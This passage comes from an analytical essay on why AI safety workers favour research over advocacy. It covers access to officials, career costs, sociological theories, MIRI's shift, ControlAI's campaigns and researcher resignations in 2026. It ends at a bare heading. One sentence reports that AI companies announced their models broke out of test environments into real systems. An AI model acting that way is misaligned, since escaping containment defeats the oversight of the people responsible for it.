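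Segerie agreed that his search for "takeover" was too narrow and added caveats, but replied that losing control of an AI system does not necessarily mean extinction. He had another AI model reread 64 submissions that his own tool had labelled as about AI pursuing its own goals. About nine of them, or 0.6 per cent of all submissions, mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. That count may be somewhat low, because the commenter had found 108 submissions and the model reread only 64.

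The low figure can't establish self-censorship, though Segerie treats it as evidence. Most organisations that write to the UN about AI don't work on extinction risk, and many may not believe in it. Even if all 45 non-technical AI safety organisations on McAleese's list had sent submissions that discussed extinction, they would have made up only 3 per cent of the total. The share could therefore easily be under 1 per cent without anyone hiding an opinion.

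A better test would take organisations that have shown concern about extinction elsewhere, for example by signing a public statement, and check whether their submissions to the UN mention it. If most left it out, that would show a gap between what they believe and what they tell the UN. Researchers would still have to ask the organisations whether they left it out from fear or because they thought another argument would work better.

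### Access to officials

A researcher may care more about being invited back to a ministry than about public opinion. Segerie takes this worry seriously, writing that officials and diplomats invite CeSIA to technical meetings partly because they see it as a serious organisation, and that international institutions limit how far pure advocacy groups can go. After an AI summit in Delhi, the policy analyst Dean Ball reported that global policy circles considered talk of very powerful AI impolite and even slightly discrediting.

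Segerie replies that other policy fields divide the work between insiders and outsiders, so if campaigning could threaten an insider's access, someone else should do it. He also thinks speaking frankly is less risky than it used to be, because so many prominent people have now spoken publicly about the danger from AI.

One weakness of this division of labour is that each organisation would prefer another to be the outsider, so there may be too few campaigners even if everyone agrees that the field needs more. Outsiders' campaigning may also harm insiders. Zhang found that *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, though by much less than it lowered their trust in *Nature*. Officials who know the organisations personally might be better than the public at telling them apart.

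Open advocacy doesn't rule out access. By Green-Lowe's count, the Center for AI Policy had 406 meetings with congressional offices while lobbying openly. Officials also meet with companies that they know are arguing for their own interests. Segerie cites figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, on 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023. Industry took part in 84, civil society in 12 and academics in only one.

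These numbers don't show how advocacy affects a particular person's access. Companies offer investment and technical information that a small nonprofit can't. Academics may ask for fewer meetings, or advise the Commission in other ways. And an official can agree to meet a campaigner but share an early draft of a law only with someone more discreet. To measure the effect, one could count an organisation's meetings and invitations to closed discussions before and after it began to campaign, and compare them with those of similar organisations that didn't campaign. Nobody seems to have done this for AI safety.

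Some organisations draw attention to the danger without publicly advocating themselves. AI Safety Connect holds large events alongside international AI summits and invites outside speakers. One of them, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.999 per cent. Segerie says some policymakers left an event shaken. The host can keep its reputation for bringing people together because the speaker takes responsibility for the estimate.

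### Careers and the opinion of colleagues

The experiments on public trust provide little evidence about careers, because colleagues, not the public, decide who gets jobs, grants and good reviews. A researcher could be popular with the public and still have trouble finding work. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, separates the fear of losing credibility with the public from the fear of losing it with other scientists.

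In surveys by Alabrese and colleagues, scientists knew that political posts could damage credibility, but also saw benefits in them. They broadly agreed that academics should limit political statements outside their expertise. By that standard, colleagues should object less to an AI researcher who calls for safety tests on AI models than to one who backs a presidential candidate. Thürmer and colleagues cite an international survey in which climate scientists generally saw little conflict between research and activism, but about half the respondents belonged to activist groups.

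Survey opinions don't show how employers make hiring decisions. AI safety employers rely heavily on recommendations from people they know, so a few colleagues' disapproval could matter more than a slight drop in public trust. Some funders also consider the trouble a controversial grantee might cause them. The later careers of the researchers who left AI companies in 2026 with public warnings may eventually provide some evidence, but these researchers are unusual, and their earlier success could protect them.

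Employers' reactions would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could show people who hire for AI safety organisations pairs of invented candidates with the same publications and experience, only one of whom had campaigned for a law or joined a protest. They could vary whether the job was in a company, a university or a policy institute. Alabrese and colleagues have already used invented academic profiles in a similar way with journalists and the public.

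Until someone measures the career cost of advocacy, AI researchers can only guess at it, and a wrong guess can still keep them in research. If they fear the public's reaction, seeing the climate experiments might reassure some who want to argue for a policy, though it would be less reassuring to those who plan to get arrested. If they fear employers' reactions, those experiments won't help much, and a promise from a few large employers that campaigning won't count against applicants might do more.

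## Sociological studies of AI safety and similar expert communities

Fear of an employer's disapproval can shape what people in a field do, but so can the field's donors, habits and self-image, which can influence even people who aren't afraid. Sociologists and political scientists developed most of the relevant ideas while studying other subjects, such as whaling and the American civil rights movement. A few researchers have since studied AI safety itself.

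### Experts who share a policy aim

Experts can change policy without campaigning. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, called a group that does this an epistemic community. It is a network of professionals with recognised expertise, and its members share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
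- standards for judging evidence
- a "common policy enterprise", meaning that they apply their expertise to a set of problems because they think people will be better off as a result.

One of Haas's examples is the international management of whaling, which involved whale scientists, industry managers and environmental campaigners. Only the scientists formed an epistemic community. Haas thought that an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermined its account of the causes, whereas an interest group would stay in it.

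Governments turn to expert communities when they are unsure what to do, often after a crisis. The experts then define the problem, rule out some options and take posts in ministries and international bodies. This resembles quiet policy work, so a field with many researchers and few lobbyists may still have a plan for changing policy.

Haas also expected experts' shared beliefs to outweigh the temptation to give advice that would help their careers. Critics say nearly the opposite about AI safety. But Haas noted that close ties discourage members from abandoning the group's beliefs, so a community could resist career incentives and still keep a mistaken belief.

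The theory doesn't imply that experts will get their way. Officials may consult them to justify a decision already made, or to delay one. A study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, in the same journal issue, found that experts could agree only on matters far from political conflict. Cross (2013) noted in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on the idea still consisted of single case studies of scientists. Such studies can show that experts sometimes shape policy, but not how often a field that relies on expertise alone succeeds.

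### Science as a contrast with politics

Scientists often claim authority by contrasting their work with something less reliable. Gieryn (1983) called this boundary work in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. Scientists do it to expand into fields that others claim, shut out rivals or protect their independence.

In 1982, for example, American officials feared that the Soviet military was exploiting American research, and the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optics conference. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences responded that the government should leave university science alone because it produced basic knowledge rather than ready-made know-how. But the same panel played down this distinction when it told legislators that America's technological lead depended on basic science and hinted that science needed more money.

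By analogy, AI researchers might describe their work as science and leave politics to others, which would protect their independence and spare them some blame. But claiming to stand apart from politics can also be an effective way of taking part in it. The panel of scientists Gieryn described was trying to change government policy, and the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, another of his examples, used public lectures to win support for science.

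The best-documented boundary in this area is between AI safety and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a growing split, with little exchange of ideas. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter about the field and its donors, that some people on the ethics side call fears about AI safety pseudoscientific. This is boundary work of the kind that shuts out rivals. It could push safety researchers toward technical papers, which are harder to dismiss as speculation, but nobody seems to have tested this.

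Attempts to define the field tend to start from research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simple view that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this view conflicts with how people in the field talk. The definition also covers only research projects, so it excludes a campaign for a safety law.

### Think tanks and foundations

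Many people in AI governance work for organisations that are neither universities nor campaign groups. In *Think Tanks in America* (2012), the sociologist Thomas Medvetz described American think tanks as caught between scholarship, politics, business and the media. A think tank needs scholarly credibility, political access, funding and press coverage, and pursuing one of these can undermine another. He argued that in the American debate over welfare, his main example, think-tank experts took influence away from academics who studied poverty.

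This helps explain why it is hard to sort AI governance staff into researchers and advocates. A policy brief has to look scholarly enough for officials to trust and be practical enough for them to use. This position between scholarship and politics may also explain some of the caution that Segerie described at CeSIA, but it doesn't force an organisation to be cautious. The Heritage Foundation, also a think tank, has fought openly for conservative policies for decades.

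Donors can also influence which kinds of organisation grow. In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied foundations' grants to the Black civil rights movement. They found that most of the money came after protest had grown, and that it favoured professional, moderate organisations. They called this "channeling". Donors might have made such grants to tame the movement, or to fund lawyers who would enforce the new civil rights laws.

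Later studies looked more closely at what donors changed. Megan Ming Francis argued in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that one donor, the Garland Fund, drew the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, away from its campaign against racial violence and toward education. This is stronger evidence of steering, because a single organisation changed its priorities. Tim Bartley showed in *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007) that foundations can also help create a field. They supported forest certification, which labels wood from well-managed forests, and drew environmental groups into it.

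AI safety looks more like Bartley's case than the civil rights movement. Foundations had no mass movement against dangerous AI to moderate, because donors were paying for research before most of the public had heard of the problem. If foundations pushed the field toward research, they did so mainly through what they chose to build. A campaign group that switched from campaigning to writing reports after taking a large grant would be good evidence of steering in the older sense, where funders redirect existing activism.

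### What interviews with effective altruists found

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) compares how effective altruists approached tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells, and AI safety. Its AI safety case draws on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in effective altruism and related movements in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London, and on 15 later interviews about AI safety.

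They found that effective altruists funded different kinds of work for different causes. For tropical diseases, these donors mostly helped distribute existing treatments, such as deworming pills, and seldom worked with scientists on new ones. For AI safety, they thought the main task was to produce academic expertise. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, had concluded that no existing field had the relevant knowledge about the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to AI research with a safety focus between 2016 and 2023.

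This counts against the idea that effective altruists fund research simply because they like it. People from the same movement, with much the same taste for argument, paid for pills when they thought a good treatment existed and for research when they thought nobody knew what to do. This pattern fits the merit explanation better, at least for the early years, but it doesn't show that they were still right to put research first once the field had hundreds of researchers.

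For some interviewees, AI safety research was the risky choice. A computer science professor said a better person might spend more time on it, but "if I did, I would stop getting funding" and could support fewer students. A graduate student doubted the arguments for AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about the moral value of future people's lives.

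The professor was comparing AI safety with ordinary computer science, so his answer doesn't show whether AI safety was a safer choice than lobbying. But it does suggest that early researchers often gave up money or status to enter the field. The AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics considered the subject "very fringe" until quite recently. Transformer is a publication about AI, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

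Another academic quoted there, Naomi Saphra, now calls it a "super, super hot topic". People who entered when the work was unpopular are unlikely to have done so for prestige, so career incentives may explain the choices of recent recruits better than those of the founders.

### Ahmed and colleagues on the field's culture

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community sustains itself by analysing four of its activities: online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

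Their opening example is an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online debates, then later takes a job building language models and reads papers from the community's forums on how to make them safer. The student encounters research and technical work at every step, and is never shown turning down a lobbying job.

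Prize competitions are the clearest case of a reward for written argument. A critic of effective altruism writes in *Epistemics part 1* that the movement's donors offered $1.5 million for short arguments about the risks of AI, and $100,000 in prizes for papers at one conference symposium. These prizes reward a task that is easy to judge, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

Ahmed and colleagues have almost the opposite worry from people who want more advocates. They think the community already greatly influences how companies, journalists and governments think about AI, and they include policy advocacy among its methods. Ahmed is openly critical of the field, and the summary of a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describes the community as propped up by its own "spiral of reproduced urgency". Ahmed and colleagues' paper appeared in a special issue on AI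 and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's editors argued that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in their main publications.

Both sets of critics could be right, because a field with few professional campaigners can still be influential if its members work in the institutions that make decisions.

Studies like these are better at finding possible causes than at measuring them. Interviews record only the reasons that people remember and are willing to give. The professor who mentioned funding was unusually frank, and others may have had the same motive without saying so. Documents overrepresent people who write. Forum posts and papers are easy to collect, whereas a lobbyist's private meeting may leave no public trace, so an analysis based on documents would make almost any field look bookish. Neither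 study was designed to measure how many people had considered advocacy and chosen research instead, so neither can show whether rewards, temperament or honest judgement mattered most.

### An elite project or a mass movement

Campos and Schiff trace AI safety's lean toward research to how the field first described its problem. Campos founded SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and Schiff studies technology policy. They base their chapter on published work, not on their own interviews or data, and call for follow-up interviews and historical research.

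Some argue that the field treated AI risk mainly as a technical puzzle, even though its members believed that everyone was in danger. The animal welfare and climate movements presented their causes as social problems early on, which gave ordinary people something to do, such as eating less meat or joining a protest. If progress depends on advanced computer science, most people cannot contribute.

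This explanation doesn't depend on pay or personality. An outgoing person with no interest in prestige might still choose research after hearing that the problem was mathematical. The explanation also implies a different remedy, since describing the problem differently could bring in new people even if the grants stayed the same.

The comparison with the climate movement is less convincing. Transformer's spring 2026 essay *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out that climate activism grew out of conversations among scientists. If such movements begin that way, AI safety may be full of researchers simply because it is young. Campos and Schiff also compare AI safety with movements that became famous. Many attempts to start a mass movement fail, and including them would make the elite strategy look better.

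A field without public support may find it hard to pressure companies and secure stable funding. In the late twentieth century, the animal campaigner Henry Spira pressured companies such as Revlon and McDonald's with advertisements and demonstrations, while also talking to their employees. Radical activists can make companies more willing to deal with moderate ones. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, though studies have found harmful effects as well as helpful ones. A broad base of small donors also protects a movement from losing its money all at once, as parts of AI safety did when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed in 2022.

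The elite strategy has also had successes. In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement got worldwide press coverage, and Campos and Schiff credit much of that coverage to the signatures. A protest movement that treated the companies as enemies would have had trouble getting their leaders to sign.

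Their chapter also shows why AI safety only partly fits Haas's definition. Its members share a goal, but they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe and about whether companies like Anthropic help or harm. Experience can't easily settle these disputes, because people can't learn about extinction by trial and error. The disagreement may itself favour research, since donors who can't agree on whether to pause AI or help a cautious company win may still agree to fund a study. If so, more political expertise among grantmakers would not produce much more advocacy until they agreed on what to advocate.

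### Insularity and distance from voters

Transformer's essay on insularity argues that AI safety has built its own system of training, funding and publishing outside universities. Its researchers, funders and company staff often live in the same few cities, and many are friends or couples. The essay says that this speeds up work but also makes it easier to mistake groupthink for truth. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues, one reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

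Insularity, like hiring for cultural fit, can preserve a lean toward research but can't explain where it came from, because a close-knit group of lobbyists could be just as insular.

The spring 2026 essay says that people in AI safety deliberately kept the public out for years. They preferred private meetings with executives and policymakers, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superhuman AI. According to Transformer, they had reason to worry, since *Superintelligence* brought the danger to a wide audience in 2014 and also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But private meetings with policymakers are a form of action, so the essay is better evidence that the field preferred quiet influence to public campaigning than that it preferred research to action.

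Some insiders share the essays' concerns. The interview project *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked experts between March 2023 and February 2024 whether the community had made any big mistakes. Transformer reports that the 17 respondents complained mainly about overly theoretical arguments and insularity. Only a couple criticised a habit of dismissing public outreach in favour of technical problem-solving. Asking about mistakes tends to elicit complaints, and 17 people are too few to show how common each complaint is.

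The policy commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement, for reasons unrelated to careers. He thinks AI safety's main strengths are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. It might also stop focusing on extinction in favour of causes that draw larger crowds, such as opposition to data centres. A 2025 poll that Transformer cites supports his point about crowds, as it found extinction last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will act on AI anyway, and that the groups that take part will shape the law.

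Organisations can also enforce moderation without donor pressure. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language. Most employers would have done the same as the Center, so the case is weak evidence of how AI safety treats ordinary campaigners, but it shows how hiring someone to reach the public can put an expert organisation's reputation at risk.

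### When the employer is an AI company

Most of these ideas assume that experts work in universities, governments or nonprofits, but AI companies employ a large share of the people who work on AI safety.

Foundation steering applies only weakly to these people. Philanthropists may have paid for their training, but a company pays their salaries and can keep them in research without any foundation's help. Medvetz's account doesn't fit them well either, since they don't have to please donors and legislators to keep their jobs.

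Haas's theory has a more basic problem when applied to AI safety. In the whaling case, officials could tell the whale scientists from the industry's managers. A safety researcher at an AI company is like a whale scientist employed by a whaling company. The researcher may know more than anyone outside, but officials have reason to wonder whose interests the advice serves. The theory applies better to staff at independent nonprofits and government institutes, even if they know less about the newest models.

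Boundary work also occurs in AI safety, but the researchers may not be the ones who draw the line. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its harms. These are two anonymous accounts of one company, but they suggest that research inside a company can carry some of the same risks as advocacy, since a paper on a dangerous ability can embarrass an employer as much as a speech can.

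Ties to companies may also discourage outsiders from acting. Campos and Schiff think that friendships and shared history with company leaders could make funders reluctant to support work that seems too hostile to the industry. They give no example of a grant refused for this reason.

Company researchers can also influence decisions that outsiders can't. Someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities may help decide whether the company releases it, yet still counts as a researcher in every headcount.

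## What happened when money and urgency shifted, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, donors put new money into AI politics and the dangers of AI became front-page news, which allows a rough test of why people had stayed in research. If the reason was career rewards, some of them should have moved into advocacy. If it was temperament, newcomers should have filled the new advocacy jobs.

### A research institute turns to communications

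The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on alignment, decided in 2024 to put policy, communications and technical governance research ahead of technical alignment research. The new objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide (Duleba, 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*).

According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference that uses AI models to check its claims, MIRI had come to think that alignment research, its own line of work, was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. This fits the merit explanation, since people who came to see research as less useful moved their effort elsewhere.

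New money for advocacy is a less likely cause of MIRI's change of direction. According to a summary of its end-of-2024 update, MIRI had about two years of reserves, and its future funding was uncertain. Longterm Wiki lists MIRI's yearly spending from 2019 to 2023 as $5.4 million to $7.7 million, so two years of reserves would be roughly $11 million to $15 million. MIRI could therefore change direction without finding a funder who approved. The Center for AI Policy did not have that freedom, because it was down to its last $150,000 in 2025.

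The change was also only a partial break with research. In a discussion of a post by Roko, a member of MIRI's communications team said that the institute had set up a Technical Governance Team and still did some alignment research, though much less than before. The staff member added that MIRI's status as a 501(c)(3), a type of American charity that can do only a little lobbying, limited its work in Washington.

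It is only partly clear who did the new work. A commenter on the MIRI announcement wondered whether staff recruited for technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could switch to outreach, which may need quite different skills. Two of MIRI's best-known researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, later wrote a popular book against building superhuman AI. But there seems to be no public count of how many other researchers changed roles and how many left. Longterm Wiki mentions significant staff cuts but not whom they affected. If most of the researchers left and MIRI hired writers in their place, the institute's shift to outreach may not mean that those researchers changed the kind of work they do.

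### ControlAI and its campaign in Canada

ControlAI has done advocacy from the start. It asks politicians to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) that it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. The report also invites donations.

ControlAI is still small. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* puts its size in 2025 and early 2026 at 9 to 15 full-time employees. About three of them briefed politicians in Britain, one worked in Canada and slightly more than one worked in the United States. Even growth from 9 to 15 would have added only six people to a field with about ten researchers for every advocate.

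Samuel Buteau, who runs the Canadian campaign, came from research. ControlAI says he has worked on AI for more than ten years and was a senior AI safety scientist at Mila, a Quebec research institute, where he worked with the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In just over nine months, the campaign briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators. Buteau briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026.

Some of them then publicly backed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls on Canada to negotiate an international ban on developing superintelligent AI, with checks on whether countries comply. Thirty-three politicians from several parties have supported it, and one MP signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois members. ControlAI has also testified before two Senate and two House committees.

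Buteau's record makes it hard to argue that a research career leaves people unable to campaign. But he is one person, and may have been unusually outgoing for a researcher. His pay at ControlAI and at Mila is also unclear, so we can't tell from his move whether money mattered.

Other people at ControlAI have technical backgrounds too. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI safety research firm Conjecture, told a committee of the House of Commons of Canada that he had helped to found ControlAI. Connor Leahy, another Conjecture co-founder, appeared before a committee of the Senate of Canada (2026) in April as ControlAI's US director. The backgrounds of the advisers who brief British politicians are less clear, and those hires would show whether a growing campaign recruits researchers or people from politics.

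A campaigner can also create openings for people who keep their research jobs. The Canadian hearings that followed ControlAI's work included testimony from David Krueger, an AI professor, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI. Buteau's work suggests that one full-time advocate can help several willing researchers take part in advocacy, though a headcount of advocates would not include them.

ControlAI's total budget does not seem to be public. The German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026) lists a donation of €110,001 to €120,000 to ControlAI's Washington entity for February to December 2025. That would barely pay for one employee, so most of the group's money must come from elsewhere. Without knowing when its income rose, one can't tell whether funding allowed the group to hire staff or its early success attracted the funding.

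### What the British campaign achieved

Segerie's argument depends on how much an extra advocate can achieve, and the British campaign gives some idea of this. By May 2026, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's British statement, which describes superintelligence as a threat to national security and asks for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. About three advisers worked on the campaign for 16 months, so each gained roughly 31 signatures per year.

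lgonza compared this with eight other British campaigns and found it among the fastest. The post discloses that its authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and that they gave ControlAI the chance to comment on a draft. The ranking also depends on whom one counts. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sat in devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament, and only about half of the remaining 93 were MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. But it had wealthy and well-connected leaders and a cause that most voters already supported, whereas ControlAI began with no contacts and a subject that few politicians knew.

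Collecting signatures is also far from passing a law. A group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, but the Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote. AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers over roughly the same period, compared with about one for ControlAI. The campaign therefore shows that a few people can get politicians' attention cheaply, but not whether they can change policy.

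### Political committees and their donors

Much larger sums went into American elections, through committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but can't give money to candidates. Public First is a network of such groups that favours AI safety rules, set up by two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm. That gift is as large as the highest rough estimate for all AI safety advocacy in 2025.

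In *The Flood*, the policy commentator Leicht describes a Democratic primary for a New York House seat in which Public First supported Alex Bores, while Leading the Future, a rival network that opposes strict regulation, spent heavily against him. Bores had $19 million in support, by Leicht's estimate, but lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start. Leicht reports that the early results disappointed many donors and that the fight gave other politicians a reason to avoid the subject of AI.

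People with political careers appear to fill the senior posts in these groups. Leicht says that when Anthropic looked for an organisation to fund, only a few established ones had credible political operatives in charge. There is no public breakdown of junior staff, so it is unclear how many came from AI safety research.

When money arrived, it went to people who were already in politics, which fits two explanations equally well. Researchers could dislike politics, as the selection effect predicts. Or donors could sensibly prefer experienced politicians, since a donor who thought only about results would also hire former members of Congress to win elections and leave the researchers where they were.

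The committees also show that money can arrive faster than a field can use it. Leicht argues that a new group in Washington needs a track record, a trusted senior operative and time to test its messages. If so, a researcher who wanted to switch in 2026 might have found many donors but few organisations able to hire them. Leicht also has critics in mind. He wants many competing groups instead of one coalition, and he liked a draft federal AI law that the main safety groups opposed.

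Leicht expects a much larger wave of donations when AI companies sell shares to the public and their employees become rich. Many of those employees care about AI safety. An employee who gives to a campaign takes political action without leaving research, and the donation may well pay for more lobbying than the employee could do in person.

### The departures of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In posts on X, he accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that within days three senators with very different views on AI were supporting the same bill.

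Coxon's case is weak evidence about safety researchers because he was not a safety researcher. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Coxon was leaving the industry. He then agreed to testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026). It is not yet clear whether he will make a career of advocacy.

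One of the bills before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation. This would reward people financially for speaking out, but not for warning that a legal activity was dangerous.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that a lack of political will was the biggest obstacle to slowing AI down. Yet he was about to join METR, which evaluates AI systems. He thought the public wouldn't demand restraint until it could see what happened inside the companies, so independent tests had to come first. His argument is plausible, though a critic might see it as a researcher's reason to keep doing research. Campaigners would have more evidence to cite if METR published alarming results.

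David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an *Atlantic* essay on 3 October, he called the company's culture broken and said AI companies should have the layers of protection found in nuclear power plants. He thought the world needed a new science of controlling AI agents as well as new laws. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's next job is unclear.

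Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) noted that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link between the dismissals and Robinson's departure, but colleagues thinking about speaking publicly could still see the dismissals as a reason to be careful.

On 8 October, in an open letter in Transformer, Yoshua Bengio called on staff who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He invited them to join people like those at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, but did not ask them to become campaigners (Bengio, 2026). He mentioned that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. That is ten times what Anthropic gave to Public First. Anyone who took Bengio's advice and went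 where the funding was would have moved from one research job to another.

Bengio also wrote that he had earlier been reluctant to take the danger seriously because of motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue the work he loved. This is a rare first-hand account of how enjoying research can distort a researcher's judgement. But it concerns whether AI is dangerous, rather than the choice between research and action. When ChatGPT changed his mind, he moved to both safety research and public advocacy.

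### Public acts and changes of career

These people all took a public position, but they did not all change the kind of work they do:

| Person | Work before | Public act | Work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Buteau | Safety research at Mila | Briefings and testimony in Canada | Full-time advocacy at ControlAI |
| Joe Benton | Safety research at Anthropic | Essay on why he left | Evaluating AI systems at METR |
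| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining research at Anthropic | Resignation posts, agreed to testify | Left the industry; next job unclear |
| David Robinson | Safety reports at OpenAI | Essay in *The Atlantic* | Unclear |
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Endorsed Coxon's warning | Same job |

Only Buteau clearly moved from safety research to full-time advocacy, and he did so before the autumn of 2026.

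Hubinger's case suggests that speaking openly had become easier for some people. The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger posted that Coxon was right, that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that earlier researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time important staff who remained at the company agreed in public. Hubinger was the head of alignment science, though, and a junior employee might not feel as safe speaking out.

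Signing an open letter requires even less commitment. In October, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Signing takes a few minutes, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many scientists would give up research for advocacy.

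### Why the cases can't isolate the effect of money

A researcher who became an advocate in the autumn of 2026 could have been responding to any of several changes. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. In September, legislators in the United States and Britain were proposing to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The same month, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio described a "global awakening" and linked it to the recent incidents. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares.

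More capable AI probably caused many of the other changes. It gave researchers a reason to think time was short, which would make advocacy more valuable on its merits. It frightened voters, so politicians became more willing to listen and campaigning became more respectable. It also raised the value of AI companies, which gave donors who work at them more money. So even if advocacy grew along with donations, that would not show whether people turned to advocacy because funding was available or because the evidence persuaded them.

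MIRI changed direction before most of this, so its case is somewhat easier to interpret. But ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had already drawn public attention to AI, so MIRI may have turned to communications partly because people were finally listening, and not only out of despair about alignment. If so, that would also support the merit explanation.

The departures are also weak evidence because people who stay in their jobs seldom make the news. Olson estimated that four AI companies had about 373 safety staff in 2026, of whom Benton and Robinson would be about half of one per cent. Others may have left quietly, and some may have applied for advocacy jobs without getting them. Coxon and Benton both said that many worried colleagues stay because they expect a less careful competitor to take the lead if they stop. That could explain why someone stays at an AI company even if pay and personality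 play no part, but it wouldn't explain why someone who leaves chooses research again.

The coming share sales could provide a better test. Researchers could compare AI company employees who own a lot of shares with colleagues in similar jobs who own few. Both groups would face the same news and politics, but only the first would no longer need a salary. If the newly rich employees left for advocacy much more often than their colleagues, the need for a salary had probably kept them from leaving earlier. If they stayed in research and paid other people to campaign, money was probably not their main reason for staying.

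## Other explanations for the preference for research

An AI company employee who became rich and stayed in research might believe that research does more good. The merit explanation attributes the field's preference for research to such judgements. Open Philanthropy wrote down its version of this explanation almost two years before the LessWrong debate about buying time. It was defending its own grants, but others can check its reasoning.

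### Sign uncertainty

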